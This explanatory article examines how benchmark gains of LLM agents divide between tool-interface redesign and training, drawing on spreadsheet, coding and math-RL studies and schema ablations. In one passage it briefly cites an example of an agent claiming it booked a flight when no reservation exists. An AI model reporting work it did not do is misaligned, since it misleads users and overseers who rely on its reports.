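# Separating tool-interface gains from training gains in evaluations of LLM agents

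## What changes when a software agent's score goes up?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model joined to software it can operate. The model writes a request to run a command, open a file or read a spreadsheet cell. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. Companies and researchers use agents to repair code, edit spreadsheets and search the web, and compare them by the share of test tasks each completes.

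*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as an LLM plus its harness, which is all the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. The tool interface is the part of the harness that consists of the tools an agent can call, their names, descriptions and argument formats, and the form in which results come back. Many research teams redesign this interface first, then train the model and publish one improved score. Whether anyone can divide that improvement between the interface and the training depends on which other scores the team measured.

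### A short run and its check

In *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), Chi, Xie and colleagues trained an agent to edit Excel workbooks. In one of their example runs, the user asks the agent to copy a value from the workbook's second sheet to its first if cell B1 holds the same text on both. The model calls a tool named `inspect_range` on the two B1 cells, and the harness returns the same street address for both. The model calls `inspect_range` again on the cell that holds the value and gets back 15100. It then uses `code_interpreter`, a tool that executes Python, to write the value into the target cell, save the workbook, and reopen it to compare the two cells. They match, and the model reports that it has finished.

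A separate program then checks whether the run succeeded. It opens the saved workbook in Excel, recalculates the formulas and compares the target cells with those in a reference workbook. The run scores 1 if every cell matches and 0 otherwise. The model's own report doesn't affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation.

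A benchmark is a set of such tasks with their checks, and a benchmark score is the share of them that an agent passes. SpreadsheetBench, which Chi and colleagues used, has 912 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, supplies bug reports from real Python projects and runs each project's tests on the repaired code. A model's output varies between attempts, so researchers usually report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. (The related pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts.) In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They found that pass@1 from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points (pp, the absolute difference between two success rates) depending on which run they picked, so a published gain of two or three points can be luck.

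### What can move a score

A change in the model's weights, the tool interface, the rest of the harness, the tasks or the compute budget can raise a software agent's score.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is one saved set of them. The tool interface can change while the weights stay the same. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of the tools for a simulated household. To walk to a drawer, the model must write `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` in the first version, `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` in the second and `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` in the third. All three calls perform the same action, but the simulator rejects any call that doesn't match the version in use.

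The rest of the harness includes the general instructions, the treatment of older steps and the rule for stopping. Researchers differ on what separates it from the tool interface. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) coined the term "agent-computer interface" for a coding agent's commands and feedback, and they included the handling of the run's history. Their system shortens every result older than the last five to a single line. Kim and colleagues use "harness" only for the system prompt and the tool environment. Readers comparing two papers on "the harness" should check what each one changed.

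The tasks themselves often change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. The repairs raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but the two weakest of the 19 agents tested scored lower afterwards. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since released version 4.0, which removes 8 tasks, fixes 19 and gives every task an eight-hour time limit. They require new runs after any change to the tasks, the tools or the agent's resources, because old and new scores no longer measure the same thing.

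The compute budget covers time, memory, processors and the amount of text a model may produce. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that a Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the most generous machine settings than under the strictest, with the same harness and tasks. Differences caused by the budget can also be mistaken for harness effects. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between harnesses both running GPT 5.4, but it closed when they extended the time limit, because the weaker harness had mostly been slower. Comparing the contribution of tools with that of training therefore requires keeping the tasks, the checks and the budget the same, and preferably the rest of the harness too.

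### Training on recorded runs

Training here means any change to a model's weights after pretraining, the initial stage in which the model learns from a large body of text. Agent developers use two main training methods, both of which use records of agent runs as data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate an expert, often a stronger model. Developers collect runs in which the expert works through tasks, then adjust the weights to make the expert's words more probable at each step. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) calls this a dominant approach for improving open-source agents. Each of the 30,395 demonstrations in *Davinci-Tool* (2026) includes the task, the descriptions of the visible tools, the calls, the results and the final answer. The training objective sums the log-probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the expert wrote, given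 all the text before it. That text includes tool results, but the model does not learn to produce them. It learns which call to make after these particular tool descriptions and results. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) recorded four teacher models in one harness, Terminus-2, and tested the student models trained on those recordings in the same harness. This was a sensible control for a study of teachers, but it means the students' scores come only from the harness they had trained in.

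In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the tasks itself, without an expert to imitate. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the choices in better-rewarded attempts more likely. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) had their model try each coding task eight times and judged each attempt against the others at the same task. RL can change how an agent works as well as its final answers. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the share of spreadsheet-based office tasks in which the agent never read Google Sheets or Drive fell from 24.4% to 7.2%. Here too, the interface affects what the model learns, because the model can only try the calls its tools permit and only sees results in the form the harness gives them. Kim and colleagues state formally that the harness in use constructs the states on which the agent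 trains.

### The two-stage project

Interface design, the first stage of a typical project, was in use before training, the second. Yang and colleagues watched models struggle with an ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for editing a few lines of a file and gives no warning after an invalid edit. They built a file viewer and an edit command that shows the changed lines and rejects edits with syntax errors. They refined the design by inspecting the agent's behaviour on a set of development tasks, without changing the model's weights. Later teams kept this process and added training at the end.

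*Spreadsheet-RL* follows that pattern closely. In its minimal setting, the agent had two tools: a Python interpreter and a tool that recalculates the workbook and reads cells back. Chi and colleagues looked through failed runs and found errors that had little to do with understanding the task. When asked to delete every column with a certain word in its header, the model wrote a loop that deleted the matches one by one. Each deletion shifted the remaining columns left, so the loop skipped some columns or deleted the wrong ones. In another run, the model wrote a long formula as a Python string and got the quotation marks wrong. The team added six tools, including `delete_columns` and `fill_formula`, that handle such details inside the harness. They then used RL to train the model, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,928 tasks with the new tools in place.

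Cao and colleagues took a similar approach with a coding agent. The agent read files chunk by chunk when a search would have been quicker, and it rarely refined failed searches. They gave it a search tool that uses the structure of code and appends hints for the next query, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with that tool available. They judged the tool critical to training because, with only a shell, the model failed so many tasks (50 of 64 in one example) that it had few successes to learn from.

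### Six scores

Here, A is the original tool interface and B is the redesigned one. There are three checkpoints to compare: U, which has had pretraining and usually further training, but none for this purpose; TA, which was trained under interface A; and TB, which was trained under interface B. Each checkpoint can be tested under either interface, which gives six possible scores.

| Checkpoint | Evaluated under A | Evaluated under B |
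|---|---|---|
| U (untrained) | **headline: before** | |
| TA (trained under A) | | |
| TB (trained under B) | | **headline: after** |

Headline results usually compare the two marked cells, the untrained model with the old tools and the trained model with the new ones. For example, the abstract of *Spreadsheet-RL* reports a rise from 12.0% to 23.4% on SpreadsheetBench, but both the weights and the interface changed between those two scores. Chi and colleagues give intermediate scores in the body of the paper. The untrained model reached 15.6% with new instructions and workflow rules, and 19.3% once it also had the full set of tools. The 19.3% belongs in the cell for U under B. The other three cells stay empty.

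Some headline gains come from a different pair. Cao and colleagues report a rise from 24.4% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified. They measured both scores without the new search tool, so they compared U under A with TB under A.

With enough cells filled, a reader can calculate an interface effect (the change in score when the interface changes and the weights stay fixed), a training effect (the change when the weights change and the interface stays fixed) and an interaction (the difference in the interface effect between the trained and untrained checkpoints). With cells missing, a reader can easily credit the wrong stage. Some cells are missing because of the computing time they require. The row for U requires only more test runs, but the row for TA requires a second training run, and Cao and colleagues used 4,601 hours of H100 time (the H100 is a data-centre graphics processor) on their first.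 Kim and colleagues trained much smaller models under three harnesses, and their main set of experiments took about 1,800 hours on the newer H200.

### Who needs the division

A team with a disappointing agent has to decide what to spend money on. *AT-AT* (2026) lists the usual options as training the model, optimising its prompts and engineering the harness, and proposes improving the tools as another. It cites a report from Anthropic that redesigned tools cut task completion time by 40%. New tools take engineering time but don't require access to the weights. They may also remain useful after the model is replaced. Yang and colleagues developed an interface for GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 12.5% of SWE-bench with it, and Claude 3 Opus solved 10.5% with the same interface. Training takes processor time, and developers retrain models far less often than they change harness code, as *Don't Blame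 the Large Language Model* (2026) points out. The team can copy the tools and skip the training if most of a published gain came from the tools, but new tools alone will disappoint if most of it came from training.

The effects of better tool interfaces and training may also depend on each other. According to *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), better interfaces make fine-tuning necessary less often and more effective when it is used. A team that accepts this would want to know how much training improves an agent that already has good interfaces, which differs from how much it improves one with bad interfaces.

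Differences between harnesses also make it harder to tell from a benchmark which model is better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in one harness and 78.4% in another. For this reason, the research organisation Epoch AI reports results on this benchmark for each pair of model and harness. The model still matters a great deal. Within a single harness, scores on the same leaderboard range from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

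Changing the harness does not always change the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses on the 400 tasks of SpreadsheetBench Verified. The six runs each passed between 348 and 355 tasks, and switching harnesses changed the result on about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. But all three harnesses were general-purpose, and the model already passed almost nine tasks in ten. A 4-billion-parameter model that cannot reliably delete a column in Python has much more to gain from a tool that deletes columns.

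## How does interface work come to be credited to training?

In an invented example, an untrained model completes 20% of a benchmark's tasks with the original tools (U under A). A team redesigns the tools, and the same model completes 38% (U under B). The team then trains the model with the new tools, and it completes 50% (TB under B). A headline that training raised success from 20% to 50% would credit training with all 30 percentage points, although 18 came from the redesign and only 12 were gained after it.

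This can happen without dishonesty, because a team can build and ship the agent without ever measuring the 38%. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt described the general fault as a failure to identify the sources of empirical gains. They criticized papers that propose several changes at once without testing them separately, so that readers cannot tell which change produced the gains.

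### How the baseline ends up too low

In the simplest case, the team tests the untrained model with the old tools at the start of the project and never tests it again. The paper's headline gain can then be misleading even if every score is accurate. The abstract of *Spreadsheet-RL*, for instance, reports a rise of 11.4 points, but 7.3 of those points came from new instructions and tools, before training began. Chi and colleagues published the intermediate scores, so only a reader who stops at the abstract is likely to credit training with the whole rise.

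Some teams copy their baseline score from a leaderboard or an earlier paper, and that score depends on the harness used in the original evaluation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list cases where the same model scored very differently in two harnesses. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness and 72% to 75% in one built by its developer, xAI. A team that trained a model in the better harness and copied its baseline from the worse one could report a gain of about 14 points even if the training had no effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, papers commonly present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

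An untrained model can also fail because the harness looks for tool calls in a fixed form and cannot read the model's calls. The model may pick the right tool and the right spreadsheet cell but get an error message because it gave an argument the wrong name. When the model learns the form in training, its score rises even if it is no better at deciding what to do. The rise is credited to training because only the weights changed, but a more forgiving parser might have given the untrained model the same rise at far less cost.

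*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured a closely related problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained by RL on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions. Researchers usually score such models with an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the text. Several popular extractors look for it inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command common in mathematics. On one question about a runner's speed, the untrained model wrote that the correct answer was B, and the trained model wrote B inside a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right.

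Lyu then rescored the same outputs with an extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. The average gain from RL fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain was a change of format. The share was 77% when language models, rather than the new extractor, read the responses, and it was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. However, the 82% covers four pairs of untrained and trained models, and Lyu chose which extractors to apply to which benchmarks, so it is not an estimate for published results in general. In a 32-billion-parameter pair that used another training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked.

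Rescoring is harder to apply to agents. Lyu could rescore stored outputs because the answers were already in the text. When a harness rejects an agent's call, the agent receives an error instead of a result, and every later step may change. Measuring how much the parser lowered the untrained agent's score therefore requires rerunning the agent with a more lenient parser.

Some interface work goes unnoticed because authors describe it as part of the environment. For example, a harness can add helpful information to each tool result. In one version of ALFWorld, the simulated household that Kim and colleagues adapted, every result names the object the agent is carrying, so the agent doesn't need a separate call to find out. Most earlier ALFWorld studies listed every feasible call at each step, and Kim and colleagues note that these studies rarely flagged this as an assumption. The comparison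 is still fair if both the trained and the untrained agent get the list. But a reader who compares the trained agent with an untrained one from a paper that gave no list can mistakenly credit training with gains that came from the list.

Finally, the two runs may have had different limits on steps, text or retries. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compiled the settings behind published scores of reasoning models on one mathematics contest. The maximum answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. They found that lower limits reduce scores because models get cut off before they finish. A tight limit can also exaggerate the benefit of training if the model mainly learns to finish sooner. Retries can raise scores too. If an agent has a 20% chance of success at each attempt on every task, and the harness detects failures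 and allows one retry, the agent will complete 36% of the tasks on average (1 − 0.8²). The real increase would usually be smaller, since the agent will fail some tasks however often it tries.

### When the interface gets credit for training

The reverse error can occur when a team adapts its tools to a model it has already trained. Suppose training with the old tools has raised a model's success rate from 20% to 40%. Engineers then read its failed runs, rename arguments to match what the model tends to write, and remove a tool that confuses it, which raises the rate to 50%. If they advertise a harness that raises success from 20% to 50%, they credit the interface with 20 points that came from training.

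A careful team would report only the last 10 points as the interface effect. That figure is correct for the trained checkpoint, but it may mislead another team that wants to copy the tools, because the engineers fitted them to habits the model acquired in training. An untrained model without those habits might gain only 3 points.

Published comparisons of harnesses can mix training effects with interface effects even when the weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They count the 9.5-point difference as a harness effect. But Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. If it trained the model partly on runs in Claude Code, some of the gain may come from the match between the two, though the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much. Another company's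 model might then gain less from the same switch.

### Disputed baselines in mathematics

Researchers have argued about these errors most openly in work on mathematical reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model. Other groups tried the method on small open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and many tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The models used no tools, but they still had a simple interface made up of a prompt template (fixed text placed around each question) and an answer extractor.

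Liu, Chen and colleagues (March 2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a model's score before RL can depend heavily on the prompt template. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved none of the MATH-500 problems with R1-Zero's template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template, and 69.0% with only the question. They then used RL to train the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under the same three conditions. Its average over five benchmarks started at 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1% respectively, and with suitable training problems all three versions ended at around 40%. The apparent gain from RL was about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template. Liu and colleagues concluded that a mismatched template destroys an ability that RL then rebuilds, and they advised caution about claims of huge gains from RL alone.

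Templates can also help. Llama and DeepSeek models were more likely to answer the question when they had a suitable one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained its models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why those models do better with a bare question. Much of the 18-point gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got from dropping its own template may therefore come from its pretraining.

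Later in 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. They found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below the official figures or those from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. They attributed the low baselines to ordinary evaluation choices, such as the answer format, the parsing of answers, the sampling temperature (how much randomness is used in choosing each token) and the output limit.

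Two of the seven papers had especially surprising results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 by training it on a single problem. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and it gained 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other evaluations of the same untrained models on the same benchmark gave much higher starting scores:

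| Untrained model | Baseline in the RL papers | Re-measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Question only, in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% (Wang and colleagues) | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% (Wang and colleagues), 49.4% (Shao and colleagues) | 64.3% | 69.0% |

A gain measured against a low baseline may still be real, because a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. Subtracting the re-measured 64.3% from a trained score in another paper would repeat the error of the copied baseline. The fair test is to evaluate both models in the same set-up, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for several models with public weights. Three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, compared with 64.3% for the untrained model. Training therefore added 12 to 15 points in those cases, even against a properly measured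 baseline.

Open-RS was trained with RL from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, and its developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the evaluation and found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, did show a robust gain. The seven papers would need a similar test, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release checkpoints and the outputs behind their scores with future papers, so that others can run one.

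### How the criticised teams responded

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of format by training the model with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. This alone raised its score from 36.0% to 65.0%, so about 29 points of the 37.6-point gain required no information about which answers were correct. In the abstract of their NeurIPS version, they now state that the gain beyond format correction is 8.6 points. They thereby concede much of Chandak and colleagues' point, though they don't present the figure as a reply.

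A better extractor would not have noticeably raised this baseline, though. Wang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. It found one in 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, almost exactly the original score. They also noticed that as many as 40% of the responses ended in repetition, which may have stopped the model from reaching a final answer. So "format" in the one-example study apparently included learning to finish a solution, whereas in Lyu's experiment the untrained models had usually stated an answer that the extractor missed.

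Shao's team defended its results in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reports that they held across several prompts. The paper also reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This finding helps the team's critics, because the gain is nearly as large as the one from RL with random rewards. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 keeps the original gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. It attributes the effect of random rewards to a bias in the training algorithm, which strengthens habits the model already has from pretraining.

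Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that most of the apparent gain looked like adaptation to the template when they compared the trained model with an untrained one that received no template. They also suspected that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

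That last result is good evidence that RL can teach something beyond the format, but it doesn't settle why random rewards work on MATH-500. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) lists the algorithm's bias, memorised test problems and the general strength of the model as competing explanations, and calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and training settings.

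### How common is the error in agent research?

Nobody has measured how often papers on agents credit training with gains that came from the interface. Zhang and colleagues argue that current evaluations systematically attribute harness gains to models, so they want authors to disclose the harness. Their evidence comes mainly from cases where a new harness changed a fixed model's score. These cases show that the error could be large, but Zhang and colleagues did not check how many papers that train agents had made it.

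There is reason to expect the same problem in agent research. In mathematics, the baselines in the two RL papers were 13 to 26 points lower than other evaluations of the same untrained models, even though the interface was little more than a template and an extractor. An agent's tool interface has many more parts that can differ between papers. A missing score for U under B does not prove an error, though, because the redesign may not have helped the untrained model. Some papers also avoid the problem in their headline results. Cao and colleagues, for example, tested their coding agent without its new search tool both before and after training.

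## How much can a tool interface change a score without any training?

With the weights fixed, a new tool interface can leave an agent's score unchanged or move it by more than 70 points. The effect depends on the model, the task, and the specific interface changes.

### SWE-agent and its ablations

When Yang and colleagues coined the term "agent-computer interface", most agents worked through software built for people. They argued that language models are a new kind of user with different needs. A person can skim past clutter on a screen, but every line a model reads takes up room in its input and may distract it.

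SWE-agent had commands for finding files by name and searching for text inside them. If a search had more than 50 matches, it returned only a suggestion to be more specific. The file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time, and a linter (a program that looks for errors in code) checked each edit before it took effect. After fixing the problems they saw in development runs, the developers tried different window sizes, ways of handling the history and sampling temperatures, and kept the best combination.

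They also measured what each part contributed by removing or replacing it while GPT-4 Turbo stayed the same. These tests, known as ablations, used 300 tasks from SWE-bench:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
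| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

A difference of three points is only nine tasks, so the smaller effects may be partly luck. The edit command clearly mattered, because the shell has no good substitute for it. More surprisingly, one search tool was worse than none. It showed matches one by one, as many text editors do, and the agent often stepped through all of them until it ran out of budget.

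The paper's introduction attributes to the interface a gain of 10.7 points over an agent with only a Linux shell. But this compares an agent whose prompt included a worked demonstration (18.0%) with a shell agent whose prompt did not (7.3%). The gain was 7.0 points when both agents had a demonstration (18.0% against 11.0%) and 9.0 points when neither did.

### What stronger models changed

SWE-agent's advantage has since shrunk. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares leaderboard results for SWE-agent with those for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model only writes shell commands. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent led by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 4.1 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Some evaluators now use no special tools. The Center for AI Safety, for example, runs every model in the same bare terminal harness to make the comparison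 fair (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

Part of the shrinkage may come from contamination rather than from tools. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions were in models' training data. A search command helps less when the model has already memorized where the bug is.

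Hu and colleagues therefore also ran their own experiments, testing ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style one. On 300 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, although OpenCode had helped some of the mid-range DeepSeek models much more. But on ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. The benefit of a fuller harness therefore doesn't always shrink as models improve. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, in which case the shrinking lead on bug-repair tasks is partly a training effect.

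Most of these comparisons change the whole harness, but one test comes closer to isolating the tool interface. It added four tools to mini-SWE-agent, for reading, writing, editing and finding files, which the model called through its built-in tool-calling format. Both models tested could already do all four things in the shell. With the added tools, the ProgramBench score rose by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about half the gain from switching to OpenCode.

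### The same actions behind different tools

SWE-agent changed both what the agent could do in one step and what it could see. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) kept the available actions fixed and changed only the tool schema, the formal list of tools with their names, descriptions and arguments. It is the cleanest test so far of how much the presentation of tools matters.

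They built a simulated environment with 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and car navigation. It has 168 operations and 2,748 user requests, each of which needs between one and six of them. Starting from the original schema, they generated 31 others with nine rewriting operators. Take `set_thermostat`, which has arguments for the zone, the mode and the temperature:

- Merging puts all the heating tools into one tool called `execute`, and the agent writes `set_thermostat` as the value of an argument. Splitting does the reverse and creates separate tools for heating, cooling and the other modes.
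- Four operators rewrite a single tool. They rename it, remove its descriptions, reorder its arguments or nest them inside another argument.
- Three operators spread one action over several calls. In the transaction version, the agent opens a transaction, writes the three values one at a time and then commits them. The other two make it look up a reference or the list of available methods first.

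To verify that the schemas were equivalent, Liu and colleagues wrote an adapter that translates every call back into the original operations. They wrote the known correct operations for each request as calls in the new schema, ran the calls through the adapter, and checked that the same operations came out and left the environment in the same state. About 50,000 checks exposed three programming errors before the evaluation and none afterwards. Scoring depends only on the operations carried out, so it doesn't favour any schema. The schemas are equivalent in that every request can be completed under each of them, but the effort can differ. For example, setting the thermostat takes five calls in the transaction version.

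Nine open models ran all 32 schemas, and two closed models ran 13 of them. Success ranged from complete failure to 97%. Merging all the tools in a domain cost the open models a median of 19 points, while splitting them, even into ten times as many tools, did little harm. The damage from merging also depended on a detail that few designers would think twice about, namely how the merged tool receives its arguments. It can take one flat list with the operation's name in front of each argument, a single object shared by all operations, or a separate object for each operation. These are the approximate success rates of four of the models:

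| Model | Original tools | Merged, flat list | Merged, shared object | Merged, separate objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 69% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |

Gemma scored almost perfectly with the format that was worst for Qwen3-4B. Newer models did better overall, but Qwen3.5-27B still lost 64 points with the shared object. Switching between equivalent schemas changed the scores of both closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, by 32 points.

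Spreading one action over several calls was even harder for most models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 28% with the transaction schema, and to 7% when it had to look up the available methods first. The newest models handled both.

Changes to the text of a single tool mattered much less. Removing descriptions, reordering arguments or nesting them changed every open model's score by at most 4 points. Replacing tool names with meaningless codes halved Qwen2.5-7B's score, from 54% to 27%, but lowered the other models' scores by at most 3 points, apparently because they could still identify each tool's function from its description.

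Many of the failed agents had chosen the right action. With merged tools, the Qwen3 models kept calling `set_thermostat` directly, although the schema offered only `execute`. When the environment carried out such calls instead of rejecting them, Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points. Adding one sentence to the prompt to explain the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B from 36% to 64%. Training also helped, but mainly with the schemas it included. The effect is similar to that of boxed-answer formatting on mathematics scores.

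Liu and colleagues repeated the test on four established benchmarks. With merging, Qwen3.5-27B lost 67 of its 73 points on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and 44 of its 53 on AutomationBench. However, these runs dropped invalid calls without an error message or a second try, which is harsher than most real harnesses. Descriptions also mattered more here, as removing them lowered the same model's BFCL score by 23 points.

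These numbers mostly show how much a bad interface can lower a score. None of the eleven rewrites in the main comparison beat the original schema by more than a point for Qwen3-4B. A team that merged all its tools into a single dispatcher might gain 60 points by rearranging them, but a team whose tools are already sensible shouldn't expect a gain that large.

### Structured calls and command lines

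Developers also disagree about the more basic choice between the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and a command-line interface (CLI). Under MCP, a widely used standard, an agent calls named tools with structured arguments, while in a CLI it types commands and flags as text. Comparisons of the two tend to change the available operations and the instructions as well. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, avoided this by generating both interfaces from one list of actions and executing the decoded actions with the same code. They tested six models in ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments).

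Neither interface was better overall. MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and CLI in 10. The typical gap was about 4 points, with one very large exception. Qwen3-14B completed 56.7% of ALFWorld tasks with CLI and 20.1% with MCP. In WebShop, the same model did better with MCP, scoring 64.4 compared with 59.5 with CLI. A team that tested only this model in one of these environments would have drawn a misleading conclusion about which interface to use.

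The two interfaces also led models to choose different actions. In WebShop, Qwen3-14B clicked more and searched less when it used MCP. Shi and colleagues compared 2,004 pairs of runs and found that 94.3% diverged, usually near the start and most often because the agent chose a different action. A more forgiving parser would therefore recover only part of the score lost to a poor interface. Shi and colleagues also tested a controller that has the model choose an action before helping it correct the form of the call. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 0.8 to 9.0 points across the six settings they tried.

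### Interfaces that add operations

Other redesigns give the agent new operations. Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, automated this kind of redesign with a system called Agent S4. One agent attempts practice tasks on a desktop computer. A second agent reads the records of those attempts and writes Python functions that would have made the tasks easier. The system keeps several versions of the resulting library, combines them, and selects among them by their scores on 16 separate validation tasks. Over 25 rounds, the selected library grew from 15 functions to 118.

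In one task, the agent must crop a watermark out of a video and export a small file. With the original library, it clicked through the video editor for 87 minutes, used up its 300 steps and failed. With an evolved library, it wrote the edit as a project file and rendered it without opening the editor's window, in fewer than 150 steps.

The headline result is that Qwen3.8-27B went from 5.56% to 25.93% on OSWorld V2, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks. The weights were the same, but the harness was not. The lower score comes from a harness in which the model could only look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. The higher one comes from Prime Agent, a harness that lets the model run Python code, manages long histories differently and prompts the model to continue if it stops early. Agashe and colleagues also report runs that all used Prime Agent, on the 92 tasks that played no part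 in selecting the library:

| Model | Function library | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 15 of 92 (16.3%) | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Original | 17 of 92 (18.5%) | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Evolved | 22 of 92 (23.9%) | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 16 of 92 (17.4%) | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Evolved | 18 of 92 (19.6%) | 49.7% |

With the harness fixed, Qwen3.8-27B completed seven more tasks with the evolved library, a gain of 7.6 points. Changing the harness added at least nine. The model completed 6 of the 108 tasks in the screenshot harness, so at most 6 of these 92, and it completed 15 of the 92 in Prime Agent without any library. Some of that gain is still an interface effect in the broad sense, because running Python is itself a new tool, but none of it comes from the interfaces that Agent S4 evolved.

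In the same table, Qwen, the model the library was developed with, gained five tasks over the original library, and GPT-5.6 Luna gained two. Differences this small could easily be chance, so they don't show that the library suits Qwen better. When Agashe and colleagues evaluated one version of the library six times on the 16 validation tasks, each run solved two to four of them. By the partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work, Luna gained slightly more than Qwen.

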